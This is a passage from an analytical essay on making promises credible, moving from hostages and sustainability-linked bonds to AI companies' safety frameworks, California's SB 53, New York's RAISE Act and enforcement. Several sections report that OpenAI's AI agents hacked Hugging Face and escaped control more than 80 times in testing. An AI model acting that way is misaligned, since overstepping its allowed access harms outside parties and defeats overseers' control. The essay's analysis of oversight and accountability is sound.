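Now the retailer hands over a hostage of $10,000, which the maker keeps if the retailer cancels. The maker recovers the cost of its tools either way, so it can charge $40,000. The retailer cancels only when the tables are worth less than $30,000, which is when they aren't worth making. The retailer's average gain rises from $12,500 to $14,500. A promiser who intends to keep its promise most of the time can therefore profit from giving a hostage, because the other side will offer better terms.

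Using money as a hostage gives the holder a reason to cheat, because the holder values it as much as the giver does. A maker who would like to keep the $10,000 could provoke the retailer into cancelling, or claim to have bought tools that it never bought. When a hostage only has to show who is a good risk, the best one is precious to the giver and worthless to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the ugly one as a hostage, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Such a hostage does not compensate a holder whom the giver lets down. Where compensation matters, Williamson suggests that knowledgeable third parties settle disputes.

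A hostage also fails if the giver doesn't value it enough. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son William as security for John's word. John broke it, and when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. A penalty can fail in the same two ways, by being too small to matter to the company or too harsh for anyone to impose.

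### Bonds that charge for a missed target

When a company borrows through a sustainability-linked bond, it sets a target, usually for cutting its emissions, and a date for meeting it. If it misses the target, it typically pays a higher interest rate for the rest of the bond's life. An outside firm usually checks the result, so *d* is close to 1, far higher than for an ordinary pledge.

The penalty for missing a target is the weak part of a sustainability-linked bond. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) covers 208 of these bonds, nearly all those issued by the end of 2021. Among the bonds whose only penalty was a higher interest rate, about 60 percent had an increase of exactly 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The average increase was 31.2 basis points. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, says the usual range is 20 to 50 basis points and finds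 no clear rationale for the popularity of 25.

Ul Haq and Doumbia also cite a study by Kölbel and Lambillon, who compared 102 such bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. Attaching a target saved the companies an average of 29.2 basis points a year in interest, while the average penalty for missing it was 26.6. The saving starts on the first day, but the penalty starts only after the target date, which on average comes 57 percent of the way through the bond's life.

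A company that borrows $100 million for ten years on these terms, with no intention of acting on its emissions, saves about $2.9 million over the term. A penalty of 25 basis points for the last 4.3 years costs it about $1.1 million, so it gains from an insincere promise even if it is certain to be caught. With *p* at 0.9 and *d* at 1, the penalty would have to exceed $3.2 million, or about 76 basis points, to deter it. The penalty needed may be lower, because about a third of the companies in the comparison saved nothing and other researchers have found smaller savings.

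Some companies have made the penalty easier to avoid. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that:

- Bonds with larger penalties had later target dates. An extra 25 basis points went with a delay of about 11 percent of the bond's life.
- About a fifth of the bonds let the company repay early on terms that could reduce or avoid the penalty. Fewer than half of the bonds with this option and a rising interest rate charged extra for repaying with the target unmet, and the average charge was small.
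- Companies with high carbon dioxide emissions were more likely to set late dates.

Companies can also choose a target they expect to reach anyway. According to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*, the Climate Bonds Initiative judged more than 80 percent of 768 bonds to be out of line with global climate goals. If a target is so easy that an insincere furniture maker would miss it only 20 percent of the time, the lowest penalty that would deter the company rises from $22 million to $100 million.

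The largest test of this design came from Enel, the Italian electricity company that issued the first of these bonds in 2019. Enel had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by 2023. IEEFA, an energy research institute, calculated that missing the target would cost Enel about €25 million a year, or 0.1 percent of its earnings before interest, tax and similar charges. Enel missed the target, and in April 2024 BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that interest would rise on five bonds worth €5.75 billion and that the miss also affected $4.75 billion of dollar notes. Enel fully disclosed the increase, but GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* criticized it for doing so inside a 500-page report, without a separate statement.

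Unlike Pryce, Enel appears to have been sincere. It had planned to spend €17 billion on renewable power between 2020 and 2023, and its emissions fell by around 30 percent in the last year alone. A penalty this small lets a sincere company set a demanding target and survive missing it, but it is also too small to deter an insincere one. IEEFA also noticed that Enel had become more cautious. In January 2024, Enel set a 2026 target only 3.8 percent below its 2025 target.

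Paying the penalty to investors gives people a reason to watch whether a company meets its target. In October 2023, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, which analyzes these bonds, used Enel's interim figures to predict that the company would probably miss its target. The institute's head of research told IPE, a magazine for pension funds, that some companies might not report their progress at all if their bonds didn't require it. Companies well outside the electricity industry have also missed targets. Sustainable Investor reports that Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor recently owed penalties.

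Issuers do seem to perform better than other companies. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that they cut their emissions about seven percentage points a year faster after issuing the bonds than companies that issued none. With penalties this low, fear of the extra interest is a less likely explanation than serious companies choosing the bonds or regular reporting keeping them committed. Investors may also accept slightly lower interest in return for stricter terms. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, 2026) estimated that companies whose bonds were distinctly more enforceable borrowed 4 to 10 basis points more cheaply, relative to their ordinary bonds. The estimate is imprecise and doesn't show that the terms caused the difference.

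A refusal to issue one of these bonds might be more revealing. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* describes a test proposed by the Anthropocene institute, in which an investor who doubts a government's published climate target asks it to issue a bond tied to that target. If the government declines, it may not believe in its own target. But it may instead dislike unusual bonds for ordinary financial reasons, so the investor should ask why.

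### Kraft, Cadbury and ARM

British takeover rules require a bidder to say how firm its promises are, partly because of Kraft's takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury. When Kraft, an American food company, bid for Cadbury in September 2009, it said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft took over in February 2010 and announced within days that it would close the factory.

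The Takeover Panel, which regulates such bids, publicly criticized Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft's belief was honest but found that the belief had no reasonable basis, because Kraft knew too little about how far Cadbury had gone in moving production to Poland. By the definition used here, Kraft was probably reckless rather than insincere. That was little comfort to the workers, who had heard the promise when Kraft needed public support for its bid.

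The Panel tightened its rules in 2011. Pfizer's promises about jobs and research in its failed bid for AstraZeneca later raised similar doubts, and in 2015 the Panel divided bidders' promises into two kinds. A post-offer undertaking is binding, and the bidder must say exactly what it will do, for how long and with what exceptions. The Panel can appoint someone to monitor compliance and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking. A post-offer intention statement must be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it, but the bidder may later change its mind if it explains why.

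When the Japanese company SoftBank bought ARM, a British chip designer, for about £24 billion in 2016, it chose to give undertakings that it would keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. The five years ended in September 2021. The following March, after a plan to sell ARM to Nvidia had collapsed, ARM said it would cut up to 15 percent of its staff, many of them in Britain. The cuts show how little an undertaking protects after it expires. They don't show that SoftBank was insincere, because it hadn't promised to keep the jobs for longer.

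A bidder's choice between the two labels is an easy way to learn about its intentions, because a bidder who plans to close a factory has good reason to avoid the binding one. An honest bidder who hasn't yet seen the factory's accounts will avoid it too, so choosing the weaker label is evidence of doubt more than of deceit, though workers and ministers would want to know about either.

### What an AI company could put at stake

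An AI company could deposit money with a third party that it would lose if it broke its promise. Suppose being believed is worth $200 million to the company, because it makes hiring easier and regulators friendlier, and an auditor would detect 80 percent of breaches. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.3 as before, the deposit should be between $278 million and $833 million.

A promise to pause needs a far larger deposit, because it is tested only if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the probability that an insincere company breaks the promise falls from 0.9 to 0.18, and for a sincere company it falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The deposit must then be between $1.4 billion and $4.2 billion. Even a deposit in that range might not make the company pause, since a company that would lose $5 billion by pausing would rather forfeit a $3 billion deposit.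 Paying the deposit could still have been evidence that the company was sincere at the time, because a company that already expected to break the promise would have been less willing to pay.

The forfeited money should go to someone with no influence over the verdict. A competitor, campaign group or auditor that stood to receive $1 billion would have a strong reason to allege a breach. An unrelated charity would be safer, because those who can influence the verdict would not profit from finding a breach.

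It is easier to attach penalties to promises that come due every year, such as a minimum amount of safety spending. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety aims that the company says are not hard commitments. Such spending would be what Quek calls an installment cost. If the company fixed the amounts and dates in advance, the commitment would also provide the evidence of planning that OpenAI's computing pledge lacked.

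Someone outside the company must also decide what counts as safety work. Otherwise a company could meet almost any spending target by relabeling product work, as OpenAI's second computing pledge would have allowed. Wang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the White House commitments, recommending that future ones have clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them. Even an honest audit would confirm only that the company spent the money, not that the research influenced any decision about a model.

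### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Making a promise more burdensome to keep can make a company less willing to admit that the promise applies. Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its safety framework in 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic itself had to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the burden of doing so gave the company an incentive not to, which could mislead the public about the risk.

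Suppose a company has promised to pause if it crosses a threshold. Pausing would cost it $1 billion, the penalty for hiding the crossing is $3 billion, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out. Hiding it costs $300 million on average, so a company that cares only about money says nothing. Adding stricter safeguards to the promise increases the incentive to hide, because admitting the crossing then costs more. The company can hide it without anyone lying outright, because test results are often ambiguous and the staff who interpret them know what a bad result would cost.

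An escape clause for competition doesn't remove the incentive to be insincere. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its promise and relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot.

Whether outside judgment makes it cheaper for a company to declare a crossed threshold than to hide it depends on how well the testers can do their work. If independent testers would catch a crossed threshold 60 percent of the time, hiding it costs the company $1.8 billion on average, which is more than declaring it would cost. But if the company gives them an early version of the model, or three days instead of three weeks, their chance of catching it might fall to 20 percent. Hiding it then costs $600 million on average, which is less than declaring it would cost. Outside judgment therefore reduces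 the incentive to misreport a result, but the company still has an incentive to avoid getting one. To counter that incentive, the testers would need to choose their own tests, on a schedule fixed in advance, with access to models that the company uses only internally. Their income should not depend on the company inviting them back.

Testers also make mistakes. If they wrongly announced that a threshold had been crossed 10 percent of the time, a sincere company would lose an average of $100 million to needless pauses, half of what it gains by being believed. Some sincere companies would therefore decline to make the commitment, just as they would if the penalty were too high.

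Anthropic argues that broad external review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organizations would help create them. Under version 3.0 of the framework, an outside party reviews a risk report only if Anthropic has a model that meets a very demanding definition of "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published report. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold, and therefore whether the review is required.

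Another remedy is to make the declaration less burdensome for the company. If a framework has many small steps, each requiring a modest new safeguard, a company has less reason to hide that it has reached one than if a single step triggers drastic requirements. Anthropic has gone further and largely separated the declaration from its consequences. It can now report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still release its model. This removes much of the reason to hide bad news, but also most of the burden that the declaration imposed. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract far less attention than a pause would have.

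### Promises that depend on competitors

A company's promise to pause if its competitors do may never be tested. If there is a 10 percent chance that the competitors will pause, the deposit would have to be ten times the earlier range of $278 million to $833 million.

It also matters whether a condition lets competitors raise the standard or lower it. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Competitors can only raise Anthropic's standard through this clause, whereas the escape clauses let them lower it. The promise's weakness is that Anthropic judges both the evidence and the cost.

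Companies could test each other's conditional promises by turning them into a contract. The contract would specify which competitors must sign, what each must stop doing, who checks, and how much each forfeits if it carries on. It would bind nobody until all of them had signed, so a company that sincerely wants to stop if the others do would risk little by signing first. A company that refuses a contract containing the conditions it asked for in public should have to explain why. It might have a good reason, since agreements between competitors to hold back a product can break competition law, but governments could remove that reason by granting an exemption.

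## What happens when the law punishes false promises?

Someone who sues for promissory fraud must prove what the promiser intended and have lost money by relying on the promise. Hardly anyone could meet both requirements with an AI company's safety framework. Some newer laws avoid this problem because the state doesn't have to establish what anyone intended. They either make a company publish what it will do and punish it for doing something else, or forbid it to advertise a promise without a plan to keep it.

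In September 2025, California enacted a law that punishes false promises by AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law made this mandatory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". But the companies must then follow the rules they have chosen.

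### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and the use of outside testers. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. When the company releases a model, it must also summarize the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results.

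The company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages those risks, or whether it is following its framework. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The law exempts a statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Dunmore's chief executive, who believed her pledge without asking whether anyone had worked out the cost, would meet the good-faith condition but probably not the reasonableness condition. The state doesn't have to prove that the company lied or that anyone relied on the statement.

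This clause might even cover a framework that a company never meant to follow. A company that publishes a framework is telling people how it intends to manage danger, and that statement is misleading if its leaders have already decided to ignore the framework. This reading is untested, and the state would again have to prove what the leaders had decided.

Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. That is far less than it might take to deter a large AI company. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer who thinks a company has broken its framework can do little except complain.

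### Changing the rules before breaking them

A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for four weeks before release, then releases a model on June 1 after one week of testing. If the framework still requires four weeks, the company has broken the law. If the company cut the period to one week on May 31, it appears to have followed its framework, and it only has to publish the new text and a reason by the end of June. The model is no safer in the second case, and people may not learn of the change until after the release. A false reason could count as a misleading statement, but a reason such as "our competitors test for less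 time" might well be true.

SB 53 therefore turns a promise to do something into a promise to do it or announce a change of mind. This should be effective against a company that forgets or ignores its framework. But a company may plan from the start to rewrite any rule that becomes expensive to follow. Its promise then has an undisclosed condition, and the law lets the company act on that condition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher regards Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause as a failure that current laws cannot address.

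Delaying when a weaker rule takes effect would close much of the gap. If the rule applied only to models whose training began after the company published the change, the company couldn't weaken a rule to accommodate a model that was about to break it. Honest companies would sometimes have to keep running a test they had found to be useless, but that seems tolerable.

Companies can also change a rule by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against the model's own misbehavior at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued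 that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune. Gallagher points out that there is no independent body to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million.

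| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to follow the published framework** | Yes | Yes |
| **Changing the framework** | New text and reasons within 30 days | The same |
| **False or misleading statements** | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
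| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | None in the act |

The main difference is that New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets this office consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks and disclose more information. The office could use that power to watch for companies that rewrite their frameworks when it suits them, but the act still lets a company change its framework first and explain later.

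President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these two laws could be prime targets.

### The Astra allegation

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to assess every new model for each kind of risk and assign it a tier from one to three, with safeguards to match. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving any tiers.

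OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Those assessments rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI has promised to halt development at that level until its safeguards are adequate, so releasing Astra implied that they were. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, a danger OpenAI's models had just demonstrated by hacking Hugging Face.

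The wording of SB 53 makes the omission hard to defend. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its new framework, it had to publish a summary when it released the model. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken the framework. OpenAI might answer that its tests for self-improving AI cover the same danger.

None of this shows that OpenAI published the framework in bad faith. Assigning a tier takes little effort, so a company that had decided to deceive people would probably have assigned one. It seems more likely that the people who wrote the legal document didn't coordinate with those who tested the models, which would be decoupling. If a court treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Gallagher gives the company's value as $730 billion, so the penalty would be about $4 for every $1 million of the company's value.

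California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. An assurance about present practice is easier to test than a promise, because the state can compare it with what the company was doing at the time.

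The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Their clear advantage for Bonta is that they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which he wants as well as a penalty. SB 53 provides only for a penalty. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

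### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the investigation began in the summer and concerns the risks AI may pose to consumers. An unnamed source in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a broad look at the safety of AI systems. In October, news reports said the agency had issued subpoenas.

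The FTC's reported explanation is about risk and doesn't mention broken promises. Commentators suggested that the agency might punish those. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has for decades brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It could treat a safety framework the same way. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Proving that it mattered could be difficult, because few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot.

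If the FTC adopted this theory, new promises would carry a risk too. Technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House one day before the FTC's announcement (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

### Europe's demand for a plan

The European Union has taken a different approach to environmental promises with Directive 2024/825, which amends its law on unfair commercial practices toward consumers and has applied since September 27, 2026. A company that advertises its future environmental performance, for instance by saying it will be climate neutral by 2040, must publish a detailed and realistic plan with measurable, dated targets. The plan must also cover the resources needed to carry it out, such as money and staff. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the company must make the findings available to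 consumers. A claim that doesn't meet these requirements is treated as misleading if it is likely to affect what consumers buy.

If Dunmore had advertised its timber pledge to European shoppers under this rule, someone would have had to look for the missing $3 million before the advertisement ran. Pryce's directors could have commissioned a convincing plan, but the expert would have returned in 2021 and 2022, while certified wood was still cheap, and found no contracts with certified mills, whereas Hallam would have had contracts to show. The directive thus makes companies produce, when they make a promise, the kind of evidence that came out at Santos only through a lawsuit.

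The directive protects consumers, but Pryce made its pledge to win a contract with a retailer, so the directive might not cover it unless the pledge also appeared in advertising. A company that publishes a good plan and then fails to meet it hasn't necessarily broken the rule. The checks will also depend on how good the expert is, and the company will probably be paying that expert.

SB 53 requires much less. An AI company must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent check that the company follows the framework, or any evidence that it has budgeted to do so.

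### Do companies respond by promising less?

The usual objection to all these laws is that companies will protect themselves by saying less. Environmental campaigners call it greenhushing when a company keeps quiet about its environmental goals. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and reported that roughly one in four did not plan to publicize its science-based emissions targets. In its next survey, published in 2024, more than half of the companies said they were communicating less about climate. Both surveys rely on companies' own accounts, collected by a firm that sells climate services, and neither distinguishes fear of the law from fear of journalists or politicians.

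An episode in Canada fits the objection more closely. In June 2024, as Parliament was passing a law that required companies to substantiate their environmental claims, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, removed the content from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new rules. The government later proposed to soften the law, saying it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The timing leaves little doubt that the law led the group to remove its content, but it doesn't show whether the group had been making claims it couldn't support, in which case the law was working, or feared lawsuits over true claims.

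Whether silence is a loss depends on who stops making pledges. Suppose a new law silences 25 of the 30 insincere furniture makers and 20 of the 70 sincere ones. Of the 55 that still pledge, 50 are sincere, so the retailer's confidence in a pledge rises from 70 to 91 percent. If the sincere makers have more careful lawyers, however, the law might silence 40 sincere makers and only 10 insincere ones. Then 30 of the remaining 50 are sincere, and confidence falls to 60 percent. A rule that requires a plan is more likely to produce the first result than a rule that punishes failure, because sincere makers usually have a plan but can't be sure of success.

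Companies can also keep a promise but weaken its wording, as JBS did when its settlement changed a "commitment" to a "goal". Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements shortly before the law took effect. It left its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the promise to pause, as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

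Anthropic's decision to keep its promise to pause in a separate voluntary policy, and out of the legal document, has an innocent explanation. A careful company would set fewer ambitious goals if each one could lead to a lawsuit, and a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But a company that was sure it would keep the promise had little to lose by putting it in the legal document. Anthropic's choice is a bit like that of a takeover bidder who offers a statement of intention when it could have given a binding undertaking. Both choices are better evidence of doubt than of deceit. Anthropic dropped the promise two months later.

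The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy arguably fits that description. The ban on misleading statements applies whichever document they appear in.

A legal document can promise as much as a voluntary one, or more. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company describes as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", is where it promised to assess loss of control. Companies also sometimes support stronger laws. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Companies can accept a rule more easily than a voluntary promise because the rule also binds their competitors.

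### Evidence from subpoenas and insiders

Even where the law doesn't require proof of intention, an investigation can reveal it. Unlike most private claimants, a state's attorney general can subpoena a company's documents before making any allegations. The California Attorney General's Office announced such a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), about six weeks before Bonta sued, and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

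According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta alleges that the company otherwise sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI is accused of repeatedly obstructing the state's inquiries. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

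Messages to outsiders would show what OpenAI told people, but to learn whether it meant to follow its policies, the state would need messages between the people who ran the tests, and the meeting minutes and budgets of the people above them. A company's reluctance to hand these over is weak evidence of guilt, since an honest company may also want to protect trade secrets or prepare for a lawsuit. SB 53 requires companies that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, which preserves some of the evidence.

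Investigators also need to know what to ask for, and employees can tell them. The case against Countrywide began with Edward O'Donnell, a former employee. SB 53 forbids AI companies to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and normally pass the reports to their directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

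The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone in the finance department who knows that nobody has budgeted for a promised pause would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection is also limited to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them, so it doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent testers.

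Suppose a safety researcher tells METR that their company skipped a test its framework required, and the company fires the researcher for sharing confidential information. METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so SB 53 may not protect the researcher, even if the report was accurate. Colleagues who see this may keep quiet, and investigators would then find it harder to learn what the company planned when it made its promises.
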